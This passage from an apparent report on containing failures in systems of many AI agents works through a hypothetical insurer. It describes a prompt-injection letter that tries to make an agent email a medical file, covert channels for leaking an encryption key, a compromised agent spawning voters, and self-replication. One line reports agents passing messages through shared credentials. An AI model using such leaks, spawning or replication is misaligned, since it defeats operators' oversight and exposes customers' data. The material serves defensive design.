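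Levels are also poorly suited to separating two rivals whose files are equally secret. Suppose the insurer covers two competing airlines and a bank, and its agents advise all three on their risks. Brewer and Nash, in *The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (1989), set out rules for financial analysts who advise competing clients. The rules group files by client, and clients by line of business. An analyst may open a client's file if they have already opened one of that client's files, or if they have never opened a file from that line of business.

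A new agent may therefore open either airline's files. Once it has read Airline A's, it can never open Airline B's, but it can still open the bank's. The system has to record every access to enforce this. Brewer and Nash use the case of an analyst who falls ill to show why fixed Bell–LaPadula labels aren't enough. Managers want a colleague to take over, but the labels don't record whether the colleague has already read a competitor's files.

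Information could still leak through a third client if one agent copied something from Airline A's files into the bank's, where an agent working for Airline B could read it. Brewer and Nash therefore allow an agent to write to a client's file only if it cannot read any other client's confidential information. Kessler (1992) observes in *On the Chinese Wall Model* that under the original rules each user can get write access to only one object, and only early on. An agent that had studied both an airline and the bank could not write reports for either.

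Anonymized data may move freely as long as nobody can work out whom it describes. If there are only two airline clients, an agent that works for one can tell that anonymized airline data describes the other.

The rules also set a minimum number of analysts, equal to the number of clients in the line of business with the most clients. A firm with five car makers as clients needs at least five analysts, and it needs more if all five analysts choose the same oil company, because none of them can then work for that company's rival.

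AI agents should make this easier, because the insurer can start one with an empty memory, whereas an analyst can't forget. But Brewer and Nash warn that the rules must apply to the user and not to each combination of user and program, or anyone could open a rival's files by switching programs. An agent's access record would have to carry over with its memory. A restarted agent that loads its old notes has in effect read everything in them, and so has any agent that consults the group's shared store.

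### Confinement and covert channels

All these models control the reads and writes that the system recognises. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Lampson (1973) asked how to stop an untrusted program from passing the private data it processes to anyone except its caller. The program might save the data in a file for its owner or send it in a message, and those routes are fairly easy to block. It might also encode the data in the bill for its services, which its owner has to see.

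One of Lampson's examples uses file locks. Many systems refuse to open a file that another program already has open. The sender opens an agreed file to send a 1 and leaves it closed to send a 0. The receiver tries to open the same file, and a refusal means 1. Two more files synchronize the programs, one to signal that a bit is ready and the other to signal that it has arrived. The sender can transmit any message this way without writing to any file.

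In another example, the sender varies how hard it works the machine, and the receiver watches how the system's performance changes. This channel is slow and noisy, but a suitable code makes it reliable as long as the effect isn't zero. Lampson kept the name "covert channel" for cases like this, while later writers also apply it to locks and similar tricks. A technical bulletin for Multics describes what it calls the classic version, in which one program fills a shared table and another tests whether the table is full. Any shared resource can become a channel if one agent can change its state and another can sense the change. (OpenAI's agents needed nothing so subtle, since their shared credentials let them leave messages in plain text.)

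Lampson notes that total isolation, in which a confined program calls no other program, would be enough to confine it. This is impractical because even ordinary requests to the operating system can leak information, so they would have to be forbidden too. A weaker rule lets the program call others that are either trusted or confined themselves. For the remaining channels, whoever calls the confined program decides in advance what an outsider will observe, such as the bill or the running time. The operating system then makes the program conform, if necessary by slowing it down or generating pointless disk activity.

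Steven Lipner replied in 1975 that operators can close the file and billing routes with little overhead, but that closing covert channels seems to slow the system unreasonably, according to lecture slides from Purdue University. Lampson's less demanding alternative is to accept some leakage and limit its rate.

The rate depends heavily on what a gateway lets through. If the insurer's medical group may answer only "covered", "not covered" or "refer to a person", each answer carries at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6 bits. A compromised agent would need at least 162 answers to leak a 256-bit encryption key, ignoring any information in their timing. If the group may write ordinary letters, the agent can encode one bit in each choice between two synonyms. With 20 such choices per letter, it could leak the key in 13 letters, probably without a reviewer noticing.

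### Splitting up dangerous combinations

In *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent*, Hyland, Jarne Ornia and colleagues (2026) apply similar thinking to whole systems of AI agents. They observe that many harms require several abilities at once. If no single agent has all of them, agents can cause the harm only by passing something across an interface between them, where the operator can log, filter or block it. They call an agent bounded if it has limits on its information, computing power, authority or available actions.

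Their main example is an agent that can access private data, reads untrusted content and can communicate with the outside world. Suppose one of the insurer's agents does all three, and a letter arrives with hidden instructions to find a customer's medical file and email it to a stranger. Only the model's own judgement can stop the agent from following those instructions and leaking the file.

Now suppose three groups split the work. A reading group opens letters in a sandbox, a records group holds the medical files, and a sending group has the email account and sends only approved text. A gateway checks each transfer between them. The reading group may pass on only a form with a claim number, a date and an amount. The records group returns one of the three fixed answers, and the sending group puts that answer into a standard letter.

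The same hostile letter can still take over a reading agent, but that agent has no medical files and no email account. The file can escape only if the gateway into the records group lets through an instruction disguised as a form entry, a records agent obeys it, and the gateway out lets through the file's contents. If each gateway misses one attack in 20 and their mistakes are independent, about one attack in 400 gets past both. If the attacks that get past one gateway also get past the other, the figure is closer to one in 20.

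In terms of the older models, the split keeps any one agent from handling information that is both secret and untrusted. It is more practical than banning all traffic between the groups because most claims fit the form, but customers with unusual questions would have to wait for a person.

The argument covers only harms that require the combination. A letter with a false repair bill leads to a wrong payment even when every field is entered correctly and no one's medical file is disclosed. *Safe AI Should be Bounded and Multi-Agent* is also a position paper and reports no experiments. It lists comparing bounded agents with a single broad system, on the same tasks and with the same resources, as an open problem.

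### Putting the pieces back together

Hyland and colleagues acknowledge that agents can reassemble the dangerous combination by delegating. Suppose the insurer relaxes the forms and lets the three groups send one another ordinary requests. A reading agent asks a records agent to prepare a summary for the person who wrote the letter, and the records agent asks a sending agent to deliver it. No agent passes a ticket to another, and the access matrix stays the same. Each agent stays within its permissions, but together they do what the company divided them to prevent.

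A check of each agent's permissions would miss this. The insurer would have to trace every route from outside content to private data and back out, and make sure each one passes a gateway that can stop the attack. A coordinating agent is an obvious weak point. Even without medical files or an email account, it joins all three groups if it reads free-text reports from the reading group and writes free-text tasks for the other two. Restricting the coordinator to forms would preserve the split, but it then couldn't explain an unusual case.

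An agent's tool calls can also look safe individually but unsafe as a sequence, according to work cited by Jing and colleagues. Security researchers call the same difficulty with documents the aggregation problem. Landwehr (1981), in *A Survey of Formal Models for Computer Security*, gives the example of a photograph of the Statue of Liberty and the caption "Location of secret Particle Beam Weapon", which might each be unclassified but become classified when combined. Landwehr also notes that carefully chosen questions can often reveal individual records in a database that releases only counts and averages. The records group's three fixed answers have the same weakness if an agent may ask about one customer any number of times.

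Even a proof that every part is safe doesn't settle the matter. If the parts of a system meet their specifications P₁ to Pₙ, and G is the property that the designer wants of the whole, then in general

P₁ ∧ … ∧ Pₙ ⇏ G

Anderson and colleagues show how this can happen with a small encryption device. It takes two secret bits, H₁ and H₂, and generates a random bit R. It publishes

L = H₁ ⊕ H₂ ⊕ R

where ⊕ gives 0 if two bits are equal and 1 if they differ. It also sends R to a secret output. Because R is random, L on its own reveals nothing about the secret bits, and the device is provably secure. Now connect the secret output to the second secret input, so that H₂ equals R. Any bit combined with itself gives 0, so

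L = H₁ ⊕ R ⊕ R = H₁

and the device publishes the secret.

Theorists have found stricter properties that do survive combination. If two systems have the property called restrictiveness, for example, the system formed by combining them has it too. But proving that a system has such a property requires an exact description of its inputs and outputs. The insurer could write one for a form with three fields, though hardly for a requirement that a summary contain no private information. Groups that exchange free text would therefore need to be tested together, and retested whenever somebody adds a link. This applies even to links between trusted groups, since the wire that broke the encryption device ran from one secret terminal to another.

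## Replicating agents and the limits of redundancy

The insurer might give several agents the same job, for example by sending each large claim to three agents and paying only if at least two approve. This helps much less if the agents tend to fail together, as with two gateways in a row.

The number of replicas the insurer needs depends on the failures they have to survive. If agents only crash, f + 1 replicas survive f crashes, because one working agent can finish the job. If agents can return wrong answers, the insurer needs 2f + 1 replicas for the right answers to outvote f wrong ones. If faulty replicas may send false, conflicting messages to the other replicas, the number can rise to 3f + 1.

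Independence matters even for crashes. If each agent's server is down 1% of the time, three independent servers are all down about a millionth of the time. But if all the agents need the same login service, and it is down 0.1% of the time, they are all unavailable at least 0.1% of the time, no matter how many replicas there are.

### How shared errors weaken a vote

Suppose three claims agents answer yes or no, and each is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the others. The majority is wrong when exactly two agents err or all three do:

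3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 0.028

Now suppose half of each agent's errors come from a cause that hits all three at once, such as a misleading clause in a policy that they all read. This is a common-cause failure, in which several components fail together for one reason. Unlike the spread of errors through links, it doesn't require any contact between the agents. The shared cause strikes on 5% of claims. On the other 95%, each agent errs independently with a probability of about 5.3%, which keeps its overall error rate at 10%. The majority is then wrong with probability

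0.05 + 0.95 × (3 × 0.053² × 0.947 + 0.053³) ≈ 0.058

More replicas remove the independent errors but can't bring the total below 5%:

| Replicas | Majority wrong if errors are independent | Majority wrong if half of errors are shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 3 | 2.8% | 5.8% |
| 5 | 0.9% | 5.1% |
| 101 | almost never | 5.0% |

Shared errors are also harder to notice. With independent errors, the three agents disagree on 27% of claims, and a unanimous decision is wrong about once in 730 times. With half the errors shared, they disagree on 14% of claims, and a unanimous decision is wrong about once in 17 times. A manager who judged the system by how often its agents agreed would think it had improved, even though it was making twice as many wrong decisions.

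*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) shows that unanimous approval can be evidence against a proposal when agents' votes are more strongly correlated on bad proposals than on good ones. If each of ten agents independently approves 80% of honest claims, all ten approve an honest claim only about 11% of the time, but a forgery designed to fool the model they share might get all ten votes.

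*Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of the 5% floor. As the number of voters grows, the chance of a wrong majority approaches the probability that something they share makes each voter more likely to be wrong than right. Milder shared influences only slow the improvement. For voters whose votes have correlation γ, where 0 means independent and 1 means identical, the effective number of independent voters is

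n / (1 + (n − 1)γ)

At a correlation of 0.1, the vote share of 1,000 agents is only about as stable as that of ten independent voters.

When a question has many possible answers, the correct one can win a vote even if the model gives it only 40% of the time, provided the wrong answers are scattered. According to *Multi-agent Scaling Across Disjunctive and Compensatory Tasks* (2026), as the number of samples from one model grows, the vote's accuracy approaches the share of questions on which the model's most common answer is right. On the remaining questions, extra copies make a wrong answer more likely to win.

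### Evidence that errors are shared

Software engineers tried voting long before language models existed, by having separate people write the same program and running the versions side by side. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such versions fail independently. Students at two universities, who were told not to discuss the work with one another, wrote 27 versions of a small anti-missile program. Each version had to pass 200 tests before being run on a million more.

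Of the 27 programs, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. If the 27 programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255 tests, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. Some of the shared mistakes came from gaps in understanding. For example, more than one student tested whether three points lay on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. Knight and Leveson concluded that voting may deliver less reliability than the theory predicts, but not that it is useless.

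In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026) repeated the experiment with AI agents in place of students. The agents, which ran on 23 models and wrote in three programming languages, produced 48 programs that passed the entry test. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million tests, where 115 were expected. Many of the programs used the circle through three points where the task called for the smallest circle containing them.

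Voting still reduced the average number of failures from 387 for single programs to 131 for groups of three, and 68% of the groups never failed, compared with 56% of the single programs. However, over half of the single-program failures came from one very bad program, which was easy to outvote. The groups that failed averaged about 416 failures each, roughly as many as an ordinary faulty program. Voting therefore made a faulty result less likely, but did little once two of the three programs shared a mistake.

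*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports a broader test, covering 224 problems and twelve models. Voting raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.90 with three programs and to 0.91 with five. These gains were less than half of what independent failures would have given, and about a quarter when all the programs came from one model. Varying the prompt made almost no difference. The programs' failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as values at the limits of what the problem allowed, where a backup would be most useful.

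*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) found that when two models on a leaderboard of 71 both answered a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected by chance. On a larger leaderboard of 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% by chance. Errors overlapped more between models from the same company, and also between more accurate models, even when they came from different companies. Better models may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger proportion of them.

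The overlap looks even larger in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters. In *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), three models made trading calls on stocks, and their majority was right 59.9% of the time, compared with about 60% for a single model. If their errors had been independent, the majority would have been right 64.9% of the time. Some of this overlap is unavoidable, because a surprising event leads all forecasters to make errors. But human forecasters face the same surprises, and their errors typically have a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.3.

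Copies of one model also often make the same choices when no answer is right or wrong. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which agents that started at the same time had to build a game together. Of the 30 agents, 18 named their branch of the code "mvp-game-loop". In another experiment, agents could build anything impressive, and more than half chose a ray tracer, which simulates light to draw images, or a compiler that can compile itself. Agents with similar projects ran into similar failures, although they could talk to one another.

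Such conformity can bring down a service even if each agent's choice is reasonable on its own. When Anthropic had agents manage job queues on a system with limited capacity, the agents flooded it with programs that checked for an opening 30 times a second. One run produced 2.4 million job requests, of which the system accepted 117. Anthropic expects agents in real use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all be Claude. But the insurer's 50 claims agents would share the same model and instructions and do much the same work.

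### Can voting make agents almost perfectly reliable?

Voting works extremely well on some tasks. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, used it on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A separate agent call handled each move, and the system kept sampling answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If an agent is right with probability p and there is only one plausible wrong answer, the right one wins with probability

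pᵏ / (pᵏ + (1 − p)ᵏ)

If each vote has a 99% chance of being right, requiring a lead of three votes leaves about one expected error in the whole puzzle, and a lead of four leaves about a 1% chance of any error. The method doesn't need several different models, but on every step the right answer must be more likely than any wrong one. Meyerson and colleagues also discarded badly formatted answers, because bad formatting often signals confused reasoning that could produce correlated errors. Each disk move has one exact answer that depends on little context, unlike a judgment about whether a repair bill is honest. Splitting that judgment into smaller steps won't help if the evidence is forged.

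Patel, Surendira and colleagues (2026), in *The Six Sigma Agent*, make a much broader claim about business tasks such as checking invoices and routing customer requests. Their system splits a job into small actions and gives each to five agents running on different models. It takes the majority answer, and adds agents, up to 13, when the vote is close. They report 3.4 errors per million actions, the Six Sigma target in manufacturing, compared with 50,000 for a single agent.

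This figure comes from a calculation that assumes independent errors, not from a count of observed ones. For 13 agents that are each wrong 5% of the time, the formula gives about one error per million; 3.4 is the standard's limit. Even with independent errors, the procedure wouldn't meet that limit on yes-or-no questions. About 30 times per million, at least four of the first five agents would be wrong, and the system would accept their answer without calling for more votes.

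Patel and colleagues also measured how strongly the agents' errors were correlated. The correlation was 0.42 for one model, 0.18 when they increased the randomness of its answers, and 0.08 across different families of models. Their own formula for correlated errors is

(1 − ρ) × P + ρ × p

where ρ is the correlation, P is the error rate of an independent vote and p is that of a single agent. With ρ at 0.08 and p at 0.05, the result is about 4,000 errors per million, more than a thousand times the headline figure. They conclude that the system could tolerate a correlation of 0.99, but this comes from an algebraic slip that solves for 1 − ρ instead of ρ. The correct limit for 13 agents is about 0.00005.

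An error rate of 4,000 per million would still be about a twelfth of a single agent's, so the design may well be worth using. But to demonstrate a rate of 3.4 per million with 95% confidence, a company would need to check nearly 900,000 actions and find no errors. In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli raise a similar objection to voting among versions of a program on which lives depend. Experiments can't establish that the versions fail independently when failure rates are very low, and they consider the other arguments for independence too weak to justify assuming it.

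### Replicas that lie

A compromised agent might tell one agent to pay a claim and another to refuse it. Computer scientists call this a Byzantine fault, after *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982), which describes generals trying to agree on a plan when some of them are traitors.

Three agents can't cope with one liar. Suppose a coordinator tells agent A to pay, and agent B reports that the coordinator told it to refuse. Agent A can't tell whether B is lying about the order or the coordinator gave two different ones. With four agents, A also hears from agent C. If the coordinator is honest, at least two of A's three reports are correct. If the coordinator is the liar, A, B and C are all honest, so they compare the same three reports and reach the same decision. In general, n agents can withstand f arbitrary faults only if

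n ≥ 3f + 1

The original procedure takes nine messages for four agents and one liar, but 3,609 messages for ten agents and three liars.

Unforgeable signatures make the problem easier, because A could then see two conflicting orders signed by the coordinator. Pease, Shostak and Lamport, in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, give 2f + 1 as enough in that case. The bound without signatures still assumes that messages arrive, that the receiver knows who sent them, and that a missing message is noticeable. Agents that share one login key would fail the second condition.

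The bound guarantees only that honest agents reach the same decision, which may be wrong. Lamport and colleagues leave a "bad plan" undefined, and they assume that working computers with the same input produce the same output. Copies of a language model may give different answers to the same question, and they can all misread the same invoice and agree on the wrong payment. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) adds that the number of compromised agents can grow as an attack spreads, whereas f is fixed in the theory. Ten replicas can tolerate three compromised ones, but a hostile letter that works on their shared model could compromise all ten.

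Agents may also be poor at reaching agreement themselves. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) asked groups of agents to settle on any number that one of them had initially proposed. With no liars, only 41.6% of runs succeeded, and the rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with 16. Adding liars mostly stopped the groups from agreeing, and rarely led them to a corrupted value. The models had at most 14 billion parameters, so stronger ones may do much better. Still, ordinary software can count votes without any negotiation between agents.

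*Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), by contrast, reports good performance with six out of seven agents (85.7%) faulty. Its method gives more weight to agents that score higher on a test of confidence. The bound still holds because it allows faulty agents to behave in any way, including faking the signal that determines their weight.

### Choosing and placing replicas

Using different models is probably the most effective way to make errors less similar, and varying the prompt is one of the least effective. But mixing models can reduce accuracy. In the tests by Nogueira and colleagues, groups of three programs from one model were slightly more reliable than mixed groups (0.92 against 0.90), probably because the strongest models supplied more of the programs that qualified. Using different suppliers also doesn't guarantee different models. Kim and colleagues found two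 models from separate companies, with no publicly known connection between them, that gave the same wrong answer on 99.9% of the questions both got wrong.

The insurer can measure the overlap on its own past claims. If two models each misjudge 100 of 1,000 claims, they would share about ten mistakes when their errors are independent, and about 53 when half of each model's errors have a common cause. The same check is useful for an agent that reviews others, since Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge marks wrong answers as correct when it makes the same mistake itself. William Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026), recommends that monitors be different models from the agents they watch, ideally from another family. He also warns that something in a shared environment, such as a company's codebase, could make many agents misbehave at once without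 any of them persuading the others.

Replicas that share inputs can fail together, which is a reason to put them in different groups. Three replicas in the claims group would read the same file store and messages, so an error in either could reach all three before they vote. If they are in separate groups, each needs to send only "pay", "refuse" or "refer to a person" through its gateway, which gives an error or attack little opportunity to spread between groups.

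However, every group with a replica needs the evidence. Two of three replicas must fail to cause a wrong payment, but any one of them can leak a medical file. If each replica has an independent 1% chance of leaking the file, using three raises the risk to about 3%. Placing replicas in separate groups therefore suits payment decisions better than decisions that depend on the most sensitive records.

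Replicas also need the same version of the policy before they vote, since two sound agents may disagree if one reads it before an update and the other after. They shouldn't share a summary that one agent wrote, or see one another's answers before voting, because a single mistake could then decide every vote. For important inputs, Lamport and colleagues recommend separate sources, such as several radars in a missile defence system. One claims agent could read the garage's invoice while another checks the parts against a price list. The replicas should also settle the vote before any agent acts, or the insurer may pay the same claim three times.

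Sometimes two replicas and a safe way to stop are enough. Knight and Leveson describe Airbus A310 flap controls that disconnected, and Swedish railway signals that turned red, when two programs disagreed. The insurer could send every disagreement to a person. With independent 10% error rates, two agents would disagree on 18% of claims and make the same mistake on 1%. If half their errors were shared, they would make the same mistake on about 5%, and no person would review those claims because the agents would agree.

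### Who may create new copies

All these calculations assume the operator knows how many replicas there are. If agents can create voters, one compromised agent in a group of ten could start nine helpers and outvote the nine honest agents. The voting service should therefore accept votes only from voters on a list that no agent can change.

The rule that a helper gets no more access than its parent doesn't limit the number of helpers. Even if each agent can create only two, there can be 2,047 agents after ten generations, counting the first. A single quota shared by the first agent and all its descendants would limit the total. *Self-Aware Recursively Self-Improving Agents for Personal Singularity* (2026) proposes that the owner control how fast new agents appear, approve a quota in advance, and keep each new agent in quarantine until it is activated.

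*Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal rules on AI agents, argues that approving each copy individually would be too slow. It would instead have the company set a policy in advance and register every copy when it is created. It would also limit how often the agents collectively may refer questions to people, because 1,000 agents each sending one question an hour would overwhelm the staff supervising them.

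The hardest case is an agent that copies itself outside the company's systems. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) defines self-replication as an agent deploying a complete working copy of itself, including the model's weights, on other machines without human supervision. It describes tests in which agents must keep a service running while the workload changes or while an automated process repeatedly shuts down parts of the service.

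Reid and colleagues warn that copies a company believes it has shut down could go on acting in its name with nobody overseeing them. They suggest capping the agents' population and total spending, and using only models that lack the ability to replicate, though they think AI developers and safety researchers should be mainly responsible for determining where that capability threshold lies. A population cap in the insurer's own launch service wouldn't cover copies on rented machines elsewhere. The insurer could still cut off these copies' access to its systems by cancelling the credentials they carry, if each agent has its own.

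## Evidence from ecosystems, cloud services and banks

Ecologists, cloud engineers and bank regulators worked with divided systems long before anyone ran 1,000 AI agents.

### Modules in living populations

In the 1970s ecologists began to suspect that damage spreads less far in a system made of modules, clusters whose members interact mostly with one another. According to a commentary in *Science* (Sales-Pardo, 2017), experimental evidence was lacking until *Effects of network modularity on the spread of perturbation impact in experimental metapopulations* (Gilarranz et al., 2017) tested the idea on springtails, tiny soil animals. Hundreds of springtails moved freely through a network of patches. The researchers sharply reduced the population of one patch and followed the effects in the others.

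In highly modular networks, the damage stayed inside the module where it began. Distance alone doesn't explain this. *Networks on the workbench* (Gilarranz, Rayfield and colleagues, 2014), an early account of the work, reports that among patches the same number of steps from the damaged one, those in its module held fewer animals afterwards than those in other modules.

The team also built a mathematical model of the system to study the drawbacks of modularity. Without disturbances, more modular networks supported smaller total populations, but the protection they gave made up for this loss when there was even a small local disturbance. In the early account, the live animals showed no such reduction, so the evidence for it comes mainly from the model.

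Whether the insurer benefits from its boundaries depends on how often failures happen. Suppose the boundaries reduce output by 3% every day, and a failure would destroy 50% of a day's output without them and 5% with them. The boundaries then increase total output if such failures happen more than once every 15 days.

The springtail result applies best to agents that stop working. An emptied patch presumably harms its neighbours by sending them fewer migrants, much as a stalled claims group would leave other groups short of work. But a forged rule keeps its full strength as it is copied, and whether it dies out depends on the thresholds for spread. *Modularity Buffers the Spread of Spatial Perturbations in Macroalgal Networks* may offer a closer comparison. It describes a field experiment from 2019 to 2023 with invasive turf algae, which grow from one patch into the next.

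The number of links may also be a poor guide to how fast something spreads. *Spread of networked populations is determined by the interplay between dispersal behavior and habitat configuration* compared springtail networks with none, 20% or all of their links rewired. A measure called algebraic connectivity predicted the spread. It is zero when a network is in separate pieces, and low when cutting a few links would separate it. For 100 agents all linked to one another, it is 100, and for two such groups of 50 joined by a single link, it is about 0.04. The insurer could calculate it from a complete list of its links.

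### Fixed and overlapping shards

Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud-computing business, divides servers for a similar reason. AWS's *Workload isolation using shuffle-sharding* starts with an example of eight servers, any of which can handle any customer's requests. If one customer sends a request that crashes a server, another server takes over the work and crashes too, and this can continue until the whole service is down.

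AWS could instead divide the eight servers into four fixed pairs, or shards, and assign each customer to one pair. The bad request then disables two servers, and a quarter of the customers lose service. Engineers call this division a bulkhead, after the walls that keep one flooded compartment from sinking a ship. When each shard is a complete copy of the service, they often call it a cell.

Fixed pairs of servers need more spare capacity than a shared pool. A speaker at Conf42 (2021), a series of engineering conferences, pointed out that a pair loses half its capacity when it loses one server. Eight pooled servers could each run at 87.5% of capacity and still absorb the loss of one, but in fixed pairs they could run at only 50%.

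Shuffle sharding lets the pairs overlap. Eight servers form 8 × 7 / 2 = 28 pairs, and AWS assigns each customer to one of them. If a customer on servers 1 and 4 brings both down, only customers with exactly that pair lose all service. Of the 28 pairs, 12 include one of the failed servers, and customers on those pairs can still use their other server. Customers on the remaining 15 pairs lose neither server. Overlap also reduces the need for spare capacity, because a failed server's customers have their second servers spread across the other seven.

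The advantage grows quickly with size. Route 53, the AWS service that translates domain names into internet addresses, has 2,048 virtual servers and gives each domain four of them. That allows about 730 billion combinations, enough for AWS to ensure that no two domains share more than two servers. When attackers flood one domain with traffic, every other domain keeps at least two working servers, and AWS can move the targeted domain to capacity reserved for handling attacks.

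The insurer could assign each repair garage to two of eight claims agents in the same way. If a garage sent an invoice that made any agent reading it crash, the damage would stop at two agents, and few other garages would notice. But overlapping pairs work less well if the invoice takes over the agents instead of crashing them. An agent under an attacker's control may go on returning plausible answers, so nobody switches to the second agent. The attacker could then interfere with every garage that uses either agent, which is 13 of the 28 pairs:

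| Arrangement of eight agents | Garages cut off if the invoice crashes agents | Garages exposed if it takes them over |
|---|---|---|
| One pool | 100% | 100% |
| Four fixed pairs | 25% | 25% |
| 28 overlapping pairs | 4% | 46% |

Overlap therefore suits failures that are easy to notice. When corruption is hidden, fixed pairs expose about half as many garages as overlapping pairs do. The 4% figure also assumes only one bad garage. Four bad garages on pairs that don't overlap would disable all eight agents.

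### Separate layers inside an agent system

AWS's 2026 guidance for agents, *AGENTREL01-BP02 Establish modular, fault-isolated layers*, recommends separating computing, memory, reasoning, orchestration and tools within each agent, so that one can fail without stopping the rest. The operator sets a maximum error rate for each connection. When a service exceeds that rate, the agent stops waiting for it and uses a fallback. For example, an agent that loses its long-term memory could work from the current session alone. It could also replace a failed model with another, or a failed search with a stored answer. Operators should also be able to switch off a faulty tool while everything else keeps running.

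This would help the insurer with its shared dependencies. If the memory service that all 20 groups use went down, the agents could still answer simple questions. But 1,000 agents would lose their memory together, because AWS's layers do not separate one group from another. The switch to a fallback also depends on detecting an error, and a memory service that promptly returned a forged rule would appear to be working normally. Fallbacks carry risks too, since a stored answer may predate a change in the policy. The guidance gives no measurements of how much the separation helps.

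### The case for modules in banking

Banks are connected mainly by loans, and a failure at one can bring down its lenders. Haldane, an economist at the Bank of England, and May, an ecologist, compared such failures with the collapse of ecosystems. In the 1970s, ecologists had found that a large, randomly assembled ecosystem becomes unstable once

m × a² > 1

where m is the average number of links per species and a is their average strength. This holds even if every species would be stable alone. With four links per species, the average strength has to stay below 0.5, and with 16 links it has to stay below 0.25.

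*Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (Haldane and May, 2011) describes a model in which more links can make banks safer. Suppose a bank fails owing 20% of its assets to other banks and repays nothing. Its lenders are the same size as it was, and each has capital worth 4% of its assets. With four equal lenders, each loses 5% of its assets and fails, but with ten, each loses 2% and survives. More links therefore make a second round of failures less likely, although any later round involves more banks.

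Agents don't get this benefit, because each recipient of a false claim receives the whole claim. False claims spread more like what Haldane and May call liquidity hoarding. When one bank calls in its loans, the banks it lent to tend to call in theirs, and the shock doesn't weaken as it spreads.

They also show that making every bank safer can endanger the system. Suppose there are five banks and five kinds of asset, and each asset has an independent 1% chance of collapsing in value. If each bank holds a different asset, each has a 1% chance of failing, and the chance that all five fail is one in 10 billion. If all five hold the same mixture of assets, each bank's chance of failing drops to about one in 380 million. But the banks then fail together, so all five failing is about 26 times more likely than before. The insurer faces a similar trade-off in deciding whether to give all 20 groups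 the single best model.

Haldane and May recommend diversity and modules, along with extra capital for the banks whose failure would do the most harm. They also support routing trades through a central clearing house, provided it is extremely robust. A gateway between groups of agents needs to be equally robust. Their case for modules is less rigorous than their case for diversity. The banks in their model are linked at random rather than grouped into modules, so the recommendation draws on comparisons with forests, power grids and computers. The physicist Neil Johnson wanted rigorous statistical tests before anyone based policy on such models. He compared relying on them to flying in a paper plane enlarged to the size of a 747, according to *Scientific American*'s *Can ecological models explain global financial markets*.

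### What the British ring-fence protects

Since 2019 the UK has required its largest retail banks to put ordinary deposits and overdrafts in a separate company, called a ring-fenced bank. The company may belong to the same group as an investment bank, but it needs its own capital and cash reserves and must deal with the rest of the group as it would with an unrelated company. Five groups now have one: Barclays, HSBC, Lloyds, NatWest and Santander.

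The Independent Panel on Ring-fencing and Proprietary Trading (2022), which the Treasury appointed, concluded that ring-fencing had helped make retail banking safer. Regulators could supervise the retail bank more easily and, in some narrow circumstances, save it when the rest of its group failed. The panel saw no gain from ring-fencing simpler banks.

Lenders seem to agree that ring-fencing makes banks safer. *The ring-fencing bonus* (Erten, Neamţu and Thanassoulis, 2026) compares the rates that the same lender charged different banks on the same day for overnight loans backed by government bonds. Groups with a ring-fenced bank paid about 3.5% less than the median rate, and the ring-fenced banks themselves paid about 10% less. The groups' discount was tiny, at 0.885 hundredths of a percentage point, but the benefit grew under stress. According to the working-paper version, lenders charged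 ring-fenced banks 58% less than other dealers when the government announced the Covid lockdown.

Erten and colleagues found that a bank couldn't get the same discount by setting up a separate retail company voluntarily. The law lets cash flow into the ring-fenced bank in an emergency but limits what the rest of the group can take out. A rule that the group could waive would presumably reassure lenders less. Isolation between agents may likewise be less reassuring if a manager under pressure can open a gateway whenever work backs up. But these interest rates only show what lenders expect. None of the five groups has failed since 2019, so the ring fence hasn't been tested by the kind of failure it was built for.

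Ring-fencing might not work as its designers intended. They put the fence around the services that seemed most critical in 2011, and planned to let the rest of a failing group go bankrupt. Regulators now also count some corporate and investment banking as critical, and much of it has to stay outside the fence. The panel therefore concluded that letting the part of a major bank outside the fence go bankrupt was no longer workable. The insurer could make the same mistake if it protected its claims group but left the payment system outside the fence. In an emergency, it couldn't shut down the unprotected part without stopping claims as well.

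Protecting one part can also weaken the other. Suppose a bank has assets of £100 billion and debts of £90 billion, which leaves £10 billion of capital. It moves half its assets but only £44 billion of its debts inside the fence. The inner bank then has £6 billion of capital and the outer one £4 billion. A £5 billion loss in the outer bank would now bankrupt it, though the original bank would have survived the same loss. *Ring-fencing in financial networks* (Bardoscia and Pang, 2023) shows that the harm can spread further, because other banks that lent to the outer bank hold riskier loans. In the paper's model, the total capital of the banking system can fall even as every ring-fenced bank becomes safer. Bardoscia and Pang assume that banks don't adjust their business in response, though real banks would. The insurer would face a similar trade-off if it moved its best reviewing agents into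 one protected group.

### The costs

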